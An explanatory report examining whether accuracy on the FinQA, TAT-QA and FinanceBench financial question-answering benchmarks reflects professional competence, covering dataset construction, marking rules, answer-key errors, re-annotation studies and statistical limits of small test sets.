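# Whether accuracy on public financial question-answering benchmarks reflects professional competence

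## What FinQA, TAT-QA and FinanceBench ask, and what their scores count

FinQA, TAT-QA and FinanceBench are public collections of questions about companies' financial reports. Researchers use them as benchmarks, or fixed tests for comparing AI systems, and people often treat a high score as evidence that a large language model can handle finance. A typical question asks for the percentage change in a company's revenue between two years. A script or a person compares each of the model's answers with the reference answer supplied with the question, and the score is the share that match.

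Professional competence here means the ability to do the tasks of a finance job to the standard that practitioners accept from one another. An equity analyst looks up revenue figures and works out growth rates, but also chooses which filings to read, builds a valuation, notices when a reported number looks odd and defends the result to colleagues. How much a benchmark score reveals about such work depends first on how the benchmark was built.

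### Where the questions come from

*FINQA* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) draws on earnings reports of S&P 500 companies from 1999 to 2019. The team excluded pages with more than one table, as well as tables with over 20 rows or complicated nested headings, which left 12,719 pages. They then hired eleven US finance professionals, such as accountants and MBAs, through the freelancing site UpWork and paid them about $2 a question to write up to two questions per page. Each question had to require a calculation, which its writer recorded as a short program. The final set has 8,281 questions on 2,789 pages. Most are short exercises, with 59% needing one operation, 33% needing two and 8% needing three or more. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the complicated tables as a first simplification, but such tables are a good part of what makes a real filing hard to read.

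*TAT-QA* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2021) contains 16,552 questions on material from 182 company reports. About 30 students of finance and similar subjects wrote them, after passing an entry test with a 95% threshold. Each group of questions is based on one table of 3 to 30 rows and at least two paragraphs that describe or complement it. Zhu, Lei and colleagues classify 38% of the questions as needing only word matching ("How much revenue came from LinkedIn in 2018?") and about 42% as needing arithmetic. One verifier checked each annotation and another approved it.

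Both datasets give the model the page or table that holds the answer. Islam, Kannappan and colleagues objected in *FINANCEBENCH* (2023) that analysts don't work this way, and they built a dataset that adds retrieval, in which the model must first find the relevant passage in a long filing or a collection of filings. Their 10,231 questions cover 40 companies traded in the United States and about 360 filings from 2015 to 2023, mostly 10-Ks, the annual reports filed with the securities regulator. Annotators asked the same 25 general questions, such as whether the company had paid a dividend in the last year, about each of 37 companies, which produced 925 questions. They wrote another 1,323 about particular companies. The remaining 7,983 (78%) were generated from templates. Two annotators extracted standard figures such as net income and total revenue from the filings, and a program combined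 the figures into ratios and varied the wording.

Only 150 FinanceBench examples are public, according to a table of datasets in *Enhancing Financial Question Answering* (2026). Islam and colleagues ran their own tests on the same 150. They took 50 from each source, so template questions make up a third of the public set, compared with 78% of the full set. The 150 questions draw on 84 filings that average 143 pages, according to *AgenticRAG* (2026). *Enhancing Q&A with Domain-Specific Fine-Tuning and Iterative Reasoning* (2024) discarded nine of the questions because of broken or missing documents and sorted the other 141 by difficulty. Of these, 53 ask for a single data point and 47 for a complex metric, while two ask for the main factors behind a change. On the 150-question set, one answer changes the score by two thirds of a percentage point.

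ConvFinQA, a 2022 offshoot of FinQA, replaces single questions with conversations in which a later question may depend on an earlier answer. Islam and colleagues count 3,892 conversations and 14,115 questions in it.

| | FinQA | TAT-QA | FinanceBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question writers | 11 finance professionals | About 30 finance students | 15 annotators, many of them junior analysts, treasury analysts or finance MBAs |
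| Questions | 8,281 | 16,552 | 10,231 (150 public) |
| Material for the model | One report page | One table and its paragraphs | Varies from nothing to the exact page |
| Form of the answer | A program that yields a number or a yes/no | Words, or a number with its scale | Free text |
| Original marking | Script | Script | People |
| Human score | 91.16% | 84.1% exact match, 90.8% F1 | None reported |

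### From a table to a mark

Suppose a report page shows net sales of $1,000 million for 2015 and $1,052 million for 2016 (the figures are invented), and the question asks for the percentage change between the two years. A FinQA annotator would record the calculation like this:

`subtract(1052, 1000), divide(#0, 1000)`

The symbol `#0` stands for the result of the first step, 52, and the division gives 0.052. Annotators could use ten operations: six for arithmetic or comparison, and four that sum or average a table row or find its largest or smallest value. Chen and colleagues score a model in two ways. For execution accuracy, a script runs the model's program and compares the result with the answer key. For program accuracy, the script replaces the numbers with symbols and checks whether the model's program is mathematically equivalent to the annotator's. Chen and colleagues note that execution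 accuracy can credit a model for reaching the right number by luck, and that program accuracy can mark a model wrong for using a different valid method.

A chatbot naturally replies with an answer rather than a program. It might write that net sales grew by 5.2%, give the growth as 0.052, or put "5.2" under the heading "percentage change". All three can be good answers, but whether each is marked correct depends on the scoring rule.

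| Marking rule | "5.2%" | "0.052" | "5.2" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key is 0.052; script converts the percent sign | right | right | wrong |
| Key is 0.052; script drops the percent sign | wrong | right | wrong |
| Key is 5.2; script drops the percent sign | right | wrong | right |
| Key is the text "5.2%"; script compares characters | right | wrong | wrong |
| Script tolerates a factor of 100 either way | right | right | right |

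The tolerant rule accepts a profit margin of 0.05% when the correct figure is 5%, a hundredfold error that would be unacceptable in professional work.

FinQA's answer keys vary in scale and sign. Net revenue at the utility Entergy Louisiana fell from $991.1 million to $959.2 million, and the executed key in the released data is −0.03219. Deferred acquisition payments at the advertising group Interpublic fall from $34.8 million to $1.2 million, but the annotator added a final multiplication by 100, so the executed key is 96.5517. Net revenue at Entergy Texas fell from $442.3 million to $440.9 million, and FinQA stores this change both as a readable "0.3%" and as an executed −0.00317. Whether a model's answer of "−0.3%" is marked correct depends on which field the scoring script reads.

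Zhu and colleagues dealt with some of this by making the scale (thousand, million, percent and so on) part of the answer. They report exact match, which requires the whole answer to agree with the key, and F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. A numerical answer gets an F1 of zero unless the number multiplied by its scale equals the key. Their version of the metric also counts the minus sign, which the original ignored. In one of their sample errors, the model got the scale wrong, giving a closing share price of 0.22 as 0.22 million.

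Islam and colleagues graded 2,400 model answers on FinanceBench by hand, sorting them into correct, incorrect and failures to answer. They forgave small rounding errors and answers in billions where the question asked for millions, and they accepted answers that differed from the key if they were valid. They marked a right answer incorrect if its reasoning openly contradicted the evidence. This is closer to how a supervisor would read the work, but it is slow, and later users have turned to a model judge, a language model that marks another model's answers. *AgenticRAG* evaluates answers with a model judge and manual review, while *FINESSE-Bench* (Stanishevskii, Zmitrovich and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5.2 to mark every response right or wrong. Two papers can therefore report accuracy on the same questions but differ in what they count as correct.

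### How people score

To measure human performance on FinQA, Chen and colleagues hired two more finance professionals and gave them 200 randomly chosen questions. The two averaged 91.16% execution accuracy, compared with 50.68% for crowd workers without a finance background. This gap is good evidence that FinQA requires some financial training, or at least practice with financial tables.

The professionals' 91% average does not show why they missed the other nine points. A professional can lose a mark by making a slip, by reading the question in a reasonable way that its writer did not intend, or because the answer key is wrong. The two professionals' answers agreed with each other only 92.65% of the time. The 91% measures how often two competent people, working alone at $2 a question, gave the answer that a third had written down, so it should not be treated as the level at which a model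 becomes as good as a professional.

TAT-QA's human score has a weaker basis, since Zhu and colleagues got it from annotators on 301 test questions. They attribute the annotators' errors to tedious calculation, which is much less of a problem for a computer. Current models reach up to 83% on FinQA and 96% on TAT-QA in Stanishevskii and colleagues' results, but a model graded those answers, so comparing the scores directly with the 2021 human figures could mislead in either direction. FinanceBench reports no human accuracy to compare with.

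### What the builders set out to measure

FinQA has the most ambitious aim. It opens by asking whether a machine could automate the deep analysis of financial data, and its annotators were asked for questions that are "meaningful for financial analysis". But its ethics statement says that systems trained on the dataset should chiefly support human decisions, not replace experts.

In their instructions for TAT-QA, Zhu and colleagues asked for questions that would be useful in real financial analysis, but they also encouraged questions that "people without much finance knowledge" could answer. This suited their purpose, which was to test whether a model can combine a table with the text around it. But it makes the score a questionable sign of financial expertise, since they tried to avoid questions that required it. Some questions still require financial knowledge. To calculate a gross profit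 margin, for instance, the model has to know that this is gross profit divided by revenue.

Islam and colleagues are the most explicit about the limits of FinanceBench. They intended its questions to be clear-cut and straightforward, as a "minimum performance standard", and they concede that some are simplistic. They also note that every question stands alone, that none compares two companies, and that the dataset lacks the private documents that analysts in fields such as venture capital rely on. Patronus AI (2023), the company behind the dataset, announced it as a first line of evaluation, with more advanced tests to follow.

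A minimum standard can only rule a model out. If a model cannot find a company's cost of goods sold in its annual report, and the answer key is right, nobody should give it an analyst's work. If it can find the figure, it has met a low standard, but that doesn't show how it would handle a harder assignment. None of the three papers claims that a high score shows a model can do an analyst's job.

### Fidelity, coverage and difficulty

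Critics of these datasets often conflate two complaints, that the answer keys are bad and that the questions are narrow. The first complaint is about fidelity, which is how accurately a benchmark's questions, answer keys and marking rules record what a right answer is. The second is about coverage, which is the share of a stated body of financial knowledge or work that the questions sample.

The clearest failure of fidelity is a label error, where the answer key is wrong for the question as written. One FinQA question asks for the growth rate of certain Citigroup loans whose fair value rose from $1.6 billion to $2.5 billion. The readable answer is correct at 56.25%, but the stored program divides where it should subtract, producing 0.97656. A script that grades against the executed result will therefore mark every correct calculation wrong. A question can also be ambiguous, with more than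 one defensible answer but a key that accepts only one. Islam and colleagues give the example of questions about whether a company is "capital-intensive", which analysts can argue from several kinds of evidence. Re-annotation, which means checking and correcting existing questions and keys, can repair both faults.

A benchmark can have good fidelity or good coverage without the other. A thousand questions like FinanceBench's "What is Boeing's FY2022 cost of goods sold (in USD millions)?" could all have correct keys, because each has one answer (here, $63,078 million) that anyone with the filing can check. They would still test little beyond looking things up. A thousand questions spread evenly over lending, tax, hedging, valuation and portfolio management would cover far more. But if one person had hurriedly copied the keys from unchecked study notes, nobody could tell which was wrong when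 a model's answer differed from the key.

Difficulty, meaning how much knowledge and how many steps of reasoning a question requires, is another separate property. Easy questions lead to saturation, where strong models score so close together that a benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. Errors in the answer key can also cause early saturation by limiting all good models to the same maximum score.

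This way of judging finance benchmarks is recent. Stanishevskii and colleagues credit it to FinanceReasoning, a 2025 benchmark of numerical problems that revised parts of the older datasets and called for fidelity, difficulty and full coverage of financial concepts. They go further, writing that strong results on the standard public datasets need not reflect robust professional competence. They make this claim when introducing their own rival benchmark, and support it by citing the development of Fin-R1, a specialised finance model, which they think suggests the same thing. At that stage the claim is a hypothesis, though a reasonable one.

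### Three steps from a high score to the job

Anyone who concludes from a high score that a model can do financial work takes three steps, usually without separating them.

The marks have to be right. Suppose a share *e* of the keys is wrong, a model truly answers a share *a* of the questions correctly, and it reproduces the key's mistake on a share *m* of the faulty questions. If the faulty keys fall evenly over easy and hard questions, its score is

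*a*(1 − *e*) + *m e*

If 5% of the answer keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%. A less accurate model can make up part of the difference by learning the annotators' habits, including their mistakes, from FinQA's 6,251 training questions. Wrong keys therefore lower some models' scores more than others, and this does the most damage at the top of the ranking, where only a few points separate the models.

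The questions also have to represent the work professionals do. A score can be accurate and still cover only part of the job. One way to check for this problem is the transfer gap, which is a model's accuracy on the public datasets minus its accuracy on another group of finance tests. A large gap is a warning sign but not conclusive, because the other tests may be harder or have poor answer keys.

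Finally, a model that does well on a benchmark also has to do well under working conditions. Islam and colleagues tested GPT-4-Turbo, a leading model of 2023, on the same 150 questions in several setups. It answered 85% correctly when given the evidence pages, but only 19% when it had to find them through a search index shared by all the filings. The model is old and search tools have improved, so the size of that drop doesn't show how current systems would perform, but a FinanceBench score still means little unless the reader knows what the model had to find for itself. At work, a manager is also more likely to want a memo or a spreadsheet than a bare percentage, and a marker has to judge these against a rubric, a list of separately marked points that a full answer should contain. A model could get the growth rate right and still lose most of those points, for example by using the wrong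 year's restated figures elsewhere in the memo or by leaving out the reason sales grew.

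## Re-annotation of FinQA and TAT-QA questions

Counting label errors requires reworking each answer from the report page behind the question. In *FinanceReasoning*, Tang, E and colleagues (2025) did this for 1,083 questions derived from FinQA and TAT-QA while building their own benchmark. They corrected about one in fifteen answers and reworded another 67 questions they judged unclear or impossible to answer.

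### The recast questions

The 1,083 questions come from CodeFinQA and CodeTAT-QA, versions of the two datasets that *BizBench* (Koncel-Kedziorski, Krumdick and colleagues, 2023) recast as programming exercises. A model writes a short Python program, and a script compares the program's output with the answer key. CodeFinQA has 5,513 questions, two thirds of FinQA. CodeTAT-QA has 3,256, about a fifth of TAT-QA, and keeps only questions that can be answered from the table alone.

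Converting FinQA's formulas to Python also changed some answer keys. In one BizBench example, revenue rises from $27.8 billion to $28.9 billion and the question asks for the percentage change. FinQA's formula gives 0.0396. The Python version names each quantity and multiplies the result by 100, so the key becomes 3.96. This program is easier for a person to check, but converting thousands of formulas could have introduced new errors. It could equally have removed existing ones, if whoever converted a formula noticed, for example, that it divided where it should have subtracted.

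The question counts also differ. Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues list 844 test questions for CodeFinQA and 392 for CodeTAT-QA, while Tang and colleagues report on 795 and 288 without accounting for the rest. If the missing questions had errors that couldn't be fixed, the published error rates are too low. These problems make the rates only rough estimates for FinQA and TAT-QA. The FinQA estimate is better because CodeFinQA keeps much more of its original dataset than CodeTAT-QA does.

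### How the review worked

Tang and colleagues used eight graduate students with backgrounds in finance and computer science, plus two holders of the CFA, a professional qualification for investment analysts. Two students reviewed each question, explained any error they saw and proposed a change. The team adopted the changes both students agreed on, and the CFA holders settled the others by discussion. The team also used language models. The project, which included 908 new questions, took three months.

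Reviewers could clarify a question, correct its answer, or fill in missing steps in its program. Filling in steps doesn't change the answer, so the published totals cover only clarified questions and corrected answers. The team reviewed two harder sets in the same way: FinCode, which Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues built from accounting and CFA practice exams, and FinanceMath, whose problems require specialist formulas.

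| Dataset | Questions | Answers corrected | Questions clarified | Total changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeFinQA | 795 | 55 (6.9%) | 58 (7.3%) | 113 (14.2%) |
| CodeTAT-QA | 288 | 19 (6.6%) | 9 (3.1%) | 28 (9.7%) |
| FinCode | 47 | 6 (12.8%) | 1 (2.1%) | 7 (14.9%) |
| FinanceMath | 200 | 15 (7.5%) | 45 (22.5%) | 60 (30.0%) |

Together that makes 208 changes to 1,330 questions, or 15.6%. (Tang and colleagues also give the number of reviewed questions as 1,420, but their own 15.6% fits only the smaller figure.)

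### Five kinds of defect

Some questions could not be answered from the data provided. One in CodeFinQA asks how much long-term debt was due in 2006, but the table starts with 2007. The stored program divides the debt due in 2011 by the total, which gives 9.562%. The reviewers kept this answer and rewrote the question to match, changing the year to 2011 and asking for a percentage.

Other questions were ambiguous. A CodeTAT-QA question asks for "the change in total cost of revenue between 2019 and 2018". The cost fell from 51,896 to 48,881, so most readers would answer −3,015, but the answer key has −5.81, the percentage change. The reviewers added the word "percentage" to the question. Tang and colleagues also mention questions that ask for "the range of" some figures, where the answer could be either the two ends, 70.18 and 81.05, or the difference between them, 10.87.

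Other answers are plainly wrong. A FinCode question describes an investor who buys a five-year bond with a 6% coupon at 89.4535 and sells it after four years, with interest rates at 8.5%. The original key gives a yearly return of 3.77%, but the corrected answer is 8.71%. The program stored with the original key calculates the coupon from the purchase price instead of the face value, leaves out most of the coupons, and returns 1.99%, which doesn't match the key.

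Two other kinds of defect affect the marking or the explanation more than the answer. One FinanceMath solution put an entire statistical test in one line of code, and the reviewers wrote out the steps without changing the result. Another FinanceMath question asks for a fund's return over three years without specifying the precision, and under the old marking rules, quite different ways of writing a number counted as equivalent. The reviewers added an instruction to answer to three decimal places.

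The second and third kinds are hard to tell apart. The key of −5.81 is a wrong answer to a question about the change in a cost, so it is a label error, but Tang and colleagues list it as an ambiguity because they repaired it by changing the question. Some of CodeFinQA's 58 clarified questions may therefore have had wrong keys too, which would put the share of label errors between 6.9% and 14.2%.

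Having two reviewers per question clearly improved on the original answer keys, but the revised set still contains some of the faults it was meant to remove. The repaired debt question still omits the base of the percentage, and it gives the date as December 31, 2011, although the table describes the company's position at the end of 2006. One of the new questions concerns an employee who buys shares "at a purchase price of $40 per share" through a plan that offers a 15% discount. The key applies the discount to the $40. DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 model, treated $40 as the price after the discount, which is at least as natural a reading, but Tang and colleagues present its answer as an example of a model extracting the wrong number.

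### Scores before and after

Tang and colleagues scored two DeepSeek models on both versions. V3 is a general model, and R1 works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The "before" scores use the original questions and answer keys with the looser marking, and the "after" scores use the revised set with stricter marking.

| Dataset | V3 before | V3 after | R1 before | R1 after | R1's lead before | R1's lead after |
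|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeFinQA | 61.76 | 85.41 | 60.88 | 87.42 | −0.88 | 2.01 |
| CodeTAT-QA | 89.24 | 91.67 | 89.58 | 93.75 | 0.34 | 2.08 |
| FinCode | 80.85 | 87.72 | 82.98 | 95.74 | 2.13 | 8.02 |
| FinanceMath | 58.50 | 59.50 | 71.00 | 83.50 | 12.50 | 24.00 |

(V3's second FinCode score must contain a slip, since 41 right answers out of 47 would be 87.23% and 42 would be 89.36%.)

The corrections can't explain all of V3's improvement on CodeFinQA. V3 went from 491 correct answers to 679, a gain of 188, but the reviewers changed only 113 questions or answers. Even if V3 got all 113 wrong before the revision and right afterwards, that leaves a gain of 75 questions, or 9.4 of the 23.7 percentage points, where neither the answer key nor the meaning of the question had changed. If V3 instead answered the revised questions correctly at its overall rate of 85%, the unexplained gain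 rises to about 11.5 points. R1 gained 211 questions, so the corrections can't explain at least 98 of them.

The new answer-format rules seem the most likely explanation. The new marking accepts only numbers within 0.2% of the key, where the original accepted 1%, and this change by itself cannot raise a model's score. But the revised questions also state the unit, the percentage format and the number of decimal places, so a model that used to answer 0.0396 when the key was 3.96 is now told which form to give.

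An older result supports this explanation. Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues measured GPT-4 at 78.8% on CodeFinQA, 17 points above the "before" score of V3, a considerably newer model. Their prompt included three worked examples that showed the expected units. The test sets and prompts differ, so the comparison is loose, but it seems unlikely that V3 was that much worse at reading a financial table.

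Benchmarks outside finance have similar problems. Stanford AI Lab describes a check of the first 100 questions of GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, as scored by one leaderboard. About 30 were invalid. Over 90% of those were grading faults, such as rejecting "$4.00" when the key was "4", and the rest were ambiguous questions or wrong answer keys. Fixing the benchmark's faults moved R1 from third lowest on that leaderboard to second place.

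After the revision, R1's lead over V3 on FinanceMath nearly doubled, from 12.5 to 24 points. Tang and colleagues take this as evidence that poor keys and loose marking had hidden how much better R1 is. They may be right, but R1 answered 25 more questions correctly and V3 only two more, on a set where the reviewers had changed 60. Since the old rules ignored units and signs, stricter marking probably cancelled most of what V3 gained from better questions. Tang and colleagues changed the questions, keys and marking together and published no score with only one of them changed, so it is impossible to tell how much of the wider lead comes from better keys. FinanceMath is also a different kind of test from the descendants of FinQA and TAT-QA, on which R1's lead after the revision was only about two points.

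### The ceiling that wrong keys impose

The formula given earlier shows how far wrong keys can hold a score down:

*S* = *a*(1 − *e*) + *m e*

Here *a* is the model's true accuracy, *e* is the share of answer keys that are wrong, and *m* is the chance that the model gives the same wrong answer as the key. The first term is the score from questions with correct keys, and the second is the score from questions with wrong keys. If *e* is 6.9%, the rate in CodeFinQA, a model that is always right scores 93.1%, which is the ceiling. The table shows the score *S* for other values.

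| True accuracy *a* | *m* = 0 | *m* = 0.25 | *m* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 93.1% | 94.8% | 96.6% |
| 95% | 88.4% | 90.2% | 91.9% |
| 90% | 83.8% | 85.5% | 87.2% |

(The first row treats *a* as accuracy on soundly keyed questions only, since a model can't be right about everything and also repeat errors.)

A model with *a* = 95% that repeats half of the mistakes in the answer keys would score 91.9% and rank above a model with *a* = 97% that repeats none of them, which would score 90.3%. This is plausible even for a model that never trained on FinQA's questions, because some annotators made the kinds of mistakes that models also make.

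Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of a model's true accuracy from its score. The best FinQA result that Stanishevskii and colleagues report is 82.7%. If *e* is 6.9% and *m* is zero, the model's true accuracy is about 89%. But if no model could get the mark on any of the 14.2% of questions that Tang and colleagues changed, the maximum score is 85.8% and the same result implies a true accuracy of 96%. The model's true error rate could therefore be one question in nine or only about one in 25, depending on how often it loses the mark on an ambiguous question, which nobody has measured for FinQA.

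### A TAT-QA score above the ceiling

CodeTAT-QA's error rate of 6.6% implies an accuracy ceiling of 93.4%. But in Stanishevskii and colleagues' tests on TAT-QA, 14 of 31 models scored above 93.4%, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 95.9%. So at least one assumption behind the ceiling must be false.

One assumption is that *m* is zero. If Sonnet 4.6 answered every question with a correct key correctly, it would have had to match 37% of the wrong keys to reach 95.9%. If it answered 97% of those questions correctly, it would have had to match 80% of the wrong keys, which is hard to believe unless it had memorised them. *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset of Tamil telephone speech, similarly warns that its labels are about 97.1% accurate, so a score well above that would mean that the model agrees with the labellers' errors.

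The marking may also have affected the scores. Stanishevskii and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to judge each answer, giving it both the question and the key. It may have accepted some correct answers that disagreed with a faulty key, or overlooked a missing unit or sign. A strict script would have rejected both kinds of answer. In the formula, *m* would then reflect lenient marking as well as the model's mistakes.

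The most likely explanation is that 6.6% is too high for TAT-QA as a whole. Only about 42% of its questions involve arithmetic, and annotators have fewer chances to make a mistake on a question that asks for a phrase from the text. If 6.6% of the arithmetic questions had wrong keys and no other questions did, the overall error rate would be 2.8% and the ceiling 97.2%. Even if the 288 questions were a random sample, 19 errors would be compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 10%. With *m* at zero, Sonnet's score requires a rate of no more than 4.1%.

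Whatever the mixture, the result shows that subtracting the re-annotation's 6.6% from 100 does not give the best possible TAT-QA score. It also suggests that label errors lower scores less on TAT-QA than on FinQA, where the best models remain well below even the pessimistic ceiling.

### Why a share of failures is not a share of the dataset

Most researchers recheck only the questions that their model got wrong. This takes much less work than rechecking the whole test set, but it helps explain the model's failures rather than measuring how often the annotations are wrong.

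Khatuya, Naidu and colleagues (2025), in *Program of Thoughts for Financial Reasoning*, built a system in which a small model picks out the relevant facts and GPT-4 writes a program to calculate the answer. It scored 75.32% on FinQA's test set. They reviewed 100 of its FinQA errors and attributed 7% to a wrong, incomplete or ambiguous question or answer key, 9% to picking the wrong facts, and the rest to faulty logic.

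That 7% looks like a confirmation of the 6.9% that Tang and colleagues found, but the two numbers have different denominators. The system failed 24.7% of the 1,147 test questions, or 283 of them. If the reviewed failures are typical, 7% of 283 is about 20 questions, which is 1.7% of the test set. In general, the share of failures that wrong keys cause is

*e*(1 − *m*) / (1 − *S*)

The numerator is the share of all questions the model is marked wrong on because the answer key is wrong, and the denominator is the share it is marked wrong on for any reason. If 6.9% of FinQA's keys were wrong and the model never matched them, they would account for 14% of the failures of a model scoring 50%, 28% for one scoring 75%, and 69% for one scoring 90%. The same faulty keys therefore account for a larger share of failures as the model's score rises.

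Khatuya and colleagues may have found 7% rather than 28% partly because their system matched many wrong official answers. They trained its fact-finder on FinQA and chose its worked examples by rewarding those that led to the official answer, which helps a system learn the annotators' conventions. They also blamed the model in cases that Tang and colleagues might have called ambiguous. In one, lease obligations fell from $148 million in 2011 to $124 million in 2012, and the question asks for the variation. The system answered −24 and the official answer is 24. Khatuya and colleagues count this as a logical error about signs, though an accountant would understand either answer. Because there were only 100 failures, the true share could also easily be twice as high.

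*T²-RAGBench* (2025), a benchmark of questions about text and tables, includes a larger review of the same kind, covering 1,583 failures in which the model had the right material. About 5% came from an unclear original question, and about 6% came from the benchmark builders' rewording, which was meant to make the questions clearer. In nearly nine out of ten of the rewording failures, the builders had changed "value" to "percentage value".

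### A small verified subset

Aiera, a company that applies language models to financial transcripts and documents, came across FinQA's faults while choosing a model for its own products. It ran GPT-4-Turbo on 100 questions and got a score of zero, because the model explained its reasoning and the script accepted only a bare number. When Aiera compared these wordy replies with the keys, it found several miscalculations in the dataset. It also found that question writers used "portion", "ratio" and "proportion" interchangeably. If 30 balls out of 100 are green, the portion is 30 and the proportion is 0.3, but a FinQA question might use either word for the decimal. (Aiera's write-up then gives the percentage as 3%, which shows how easily these slips happen.)

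Aiera then verified questions by hand and published 91 of them. It doesn't say how many answers it corrected or rejected, so the subset can't be used to estimate an error rate. The subset's small size is a more serious limitation. For a model with 80% accuracy, the margin of error on 91 questions is about eight points either way at 95% confidence. Reducing it to two points would take over 1,500 questions, more than FinQA's whole test set. Aiera calculates that 91 questions are enough for a two-point margin, but this is wrong for any model scoring below about 99%. Verifying the answers removes one source of error, but with so few questions, chance can still change the ranking of models that are several points apart.

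### Using models to find human errors

Checking every answer key by hand is expensive, so several teams now use models to select which ones a person should check. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on language datasets outside finance. They combined the answers of four models and picked out the examples where the combined answer differed from the human label. Two experts then judged those examples without seeing the label or the models' answer.

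The models disagreed with 17.5% to 39.4% of the labels, depending on the dataset, but the experts found only 6% to 21% of the labels to be wrong. The human label was therefore right in most of the disputed examples. When the models' confidence was above 95%, however, over two thirds of the disputed labels were human errors. Disagreement is a good reason to recheck a label, but it does not by itself show that the label is wrong.

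Nahum and colleagues kept the original label, without checking it, wherever the models agreed with it. This method misses wrong labels that the models agree with, so it finds errors in at most a share *e*(1 − *m*) of the dataset, where *e* is the share of labels that are wrong and *m* is the share of those wrong labels that the models agree with. It also corrects only questions on which the models' answers had been marked wrong, so their scores can rise but will rarely fall.

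*Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (Spörer, 2026) applied the method to finance. Its benchmark, Financial Touchstone, consists of the same six questions about each of 495 annual reports from 22 countries, with 2,967 answers and three missing. Before the main test, Spörer had several models answer all the questions and manually reviewed every answer that a model judge had marked wrong. The review led to changes in 82 answer keys (2.8%), of which 67 had left something out and 15 had contained claims that the report didn't support.

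FinQA's answer keys are single numbers, which leave little room for missing information. But a question about a company's business segments needs a list, and companies often divide their business by product, region and customer type at once. An annotator who stops after the first division writes a key that is true but incomplete, and a model that gives the fuller answer may be marked wrong.

The 2.8% figure appears to be an undercount. Two people independently answered only 46 of the questions, so most of the answer keys came from a single annotator. Spörer reports that human annotators reached 82.8% accuracy. If careful people get about one answer in six wrong or incomplete, the set should have contained more than 82 faulty keys, unless the accuracy test was much stricter than the review. Spörer's annotators worked on the task full-time for several weeks, without deadlines and with instructions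 to double-check everything, and Spörer considers their accuracy an upper limit for analysts working under normal pressure.

Three of the twenty models that Spörer tested beat the human figure, led by Claude Opus 4.6 at 88.4%. The comparison favours the models, because their scores leave out questions for which the search software failed to find the right passage, while the annotators had to find it themselves.

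## Audits of FinanceBench and its reported scores

Most published FinanceBench scores come from the 150 public questions. Patronus AI offers these free for noncommercial use and licenses the full set of 10,231. With only 150 questions, chance alone can move a score by several points. Researchers and companies also grade the answers in quite different ways.

### What 150 questions can measure

A system that answers 138 of the 150 questions correctly scores 92%. The usual formula for the margin of error at 95% confidence is

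1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *p* is the score and *n* the number of questions. Here it gives 4.3 points either way. The formula becomes less accurate near 100%, and a better approximation, the Wilson interval, gives a range of 86.5% to 95.4%. For a score of 98.7%, or 148 correct answers, the range is 95.3% to 99.6%.

These ranges apply to further questions with the same mix of types as the public set, but template questions make up a third of that set and 78% of the full dataset. Islam and colleagues found that most of the systems they tested did worst on template questions. Suppose a system answers 43 of the 50 template questions correctly and 95 of the other 100. It scores 92% on the public set, but about 88% when each type is weighted by its share of the full dataset. The margin of error also grows to about 7.6 points, because the 50 template questions now determine 78% of the score.

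When two systems answer the same 150 questions, their scores differ only because of questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong. If there are five such questions and one system gets them all right, chance would produce a split that lopsided about one time in 16. With six, it is one in 32. So if each system runs once, a lead of fewer than six questions, or four points, cannot be statistically significant at the conventional 5% level. If there are ten such questions, one system has to get nine of them right to reach that level, a lead of eight questions, or 5.3 points.

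Developers can also tune their systems on the public questions. *Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods of automatically improving a harness, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. One method, Meta-Harness, tried nine versions on 30 FinanceBench questions and kept the best. That version scored 84.4%, compared with 81.1% for the original harness. On 45 questions not used in the tuning, it scored 67.1%, compared with 76.9% for the original. A company that develops its product on all 150 public questions and reports its score on the same 150 has no unused questions with which to detect this problem.

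### The July 2026 audit

*Provenance beats plausibility, but only if you scope it* includes an audit of the released files. Tesseract Academy published the paper on its own website in July 2026 without naming an individual author. The paper is mainly about a tool for catching wrong figures in models' answers, which Tesseract Academy tested on the 2,400 answers that Islam and colleagues had marked by hand. The audit used no language models and its code is public, so anyone can rerun it. Tesseract Academy also reproduced one of the original paper's main results from the files, which suggests that it read them correctly.

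| Check | Result | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|
| Does the quoted evidence appear on its cited page? | Yes, for all 189 extracts | None |
| Does the page number match the PDF? | All 187 pages located are one later than the number given | Can spoil tests of retrieval |
| Do the two sets of files give the same answer key? | 15 of 51 comparable numeric keys differ by a factor of 100 | Can spoil marking by script |
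| Does the key use the unit requested? | 4 of 16 percentage questions have a ratio below 1 as the key | Can spoil marking by script or model |
| Does the key appear in the cited evidence? | 32 of 51 numeric keys do not | None for marking |

The 15 answers that differ by a factor of 100 are all percentages written in two formats. For example, the main dataset file has "1.9%" where the files of model results have 0.019. A script that drops the percent sign will reject a correct answer, so a system that got all 15 right could lose ten percentage points on the 150-question set.

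This can only happen to someone who grades answers against the results files, which are meant to record how the 2023 models did. Patronus AI's copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, has only one data file, so people who use that copy never see the second set of answer keys.

The four percentage questions with ratios as answer keys are closer to real faults. If a question asks for a percentage and the key is 0.4, a marker who has read the question can work out that 40% is correct, but a model judge might accept "0.4%", which is wrong by a factor of 100. Still, four questions can move the score by at most 2.7 points. Zhu, Huang and colleagues already used a model judge that accepts equivalent formatting and units.

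Tesseract Academy also lists the page numbers as a defect and advises benchmark designers to state their numbering convention. Islam and colleagues do state theirs in the dataset repository's file descriptions, where they describe the numbers as "ZERO-indexed", meaning that the first page is page 0. Anyone who overlooks this will open the page before the one with the evidence. That mistake would invalidate a test of whether a system found the right page, but it has no effect on whether the system's answer is correct. The dataset also includes the full text of every evidence page, so researchers can give a model the evidence without using the page numbers.

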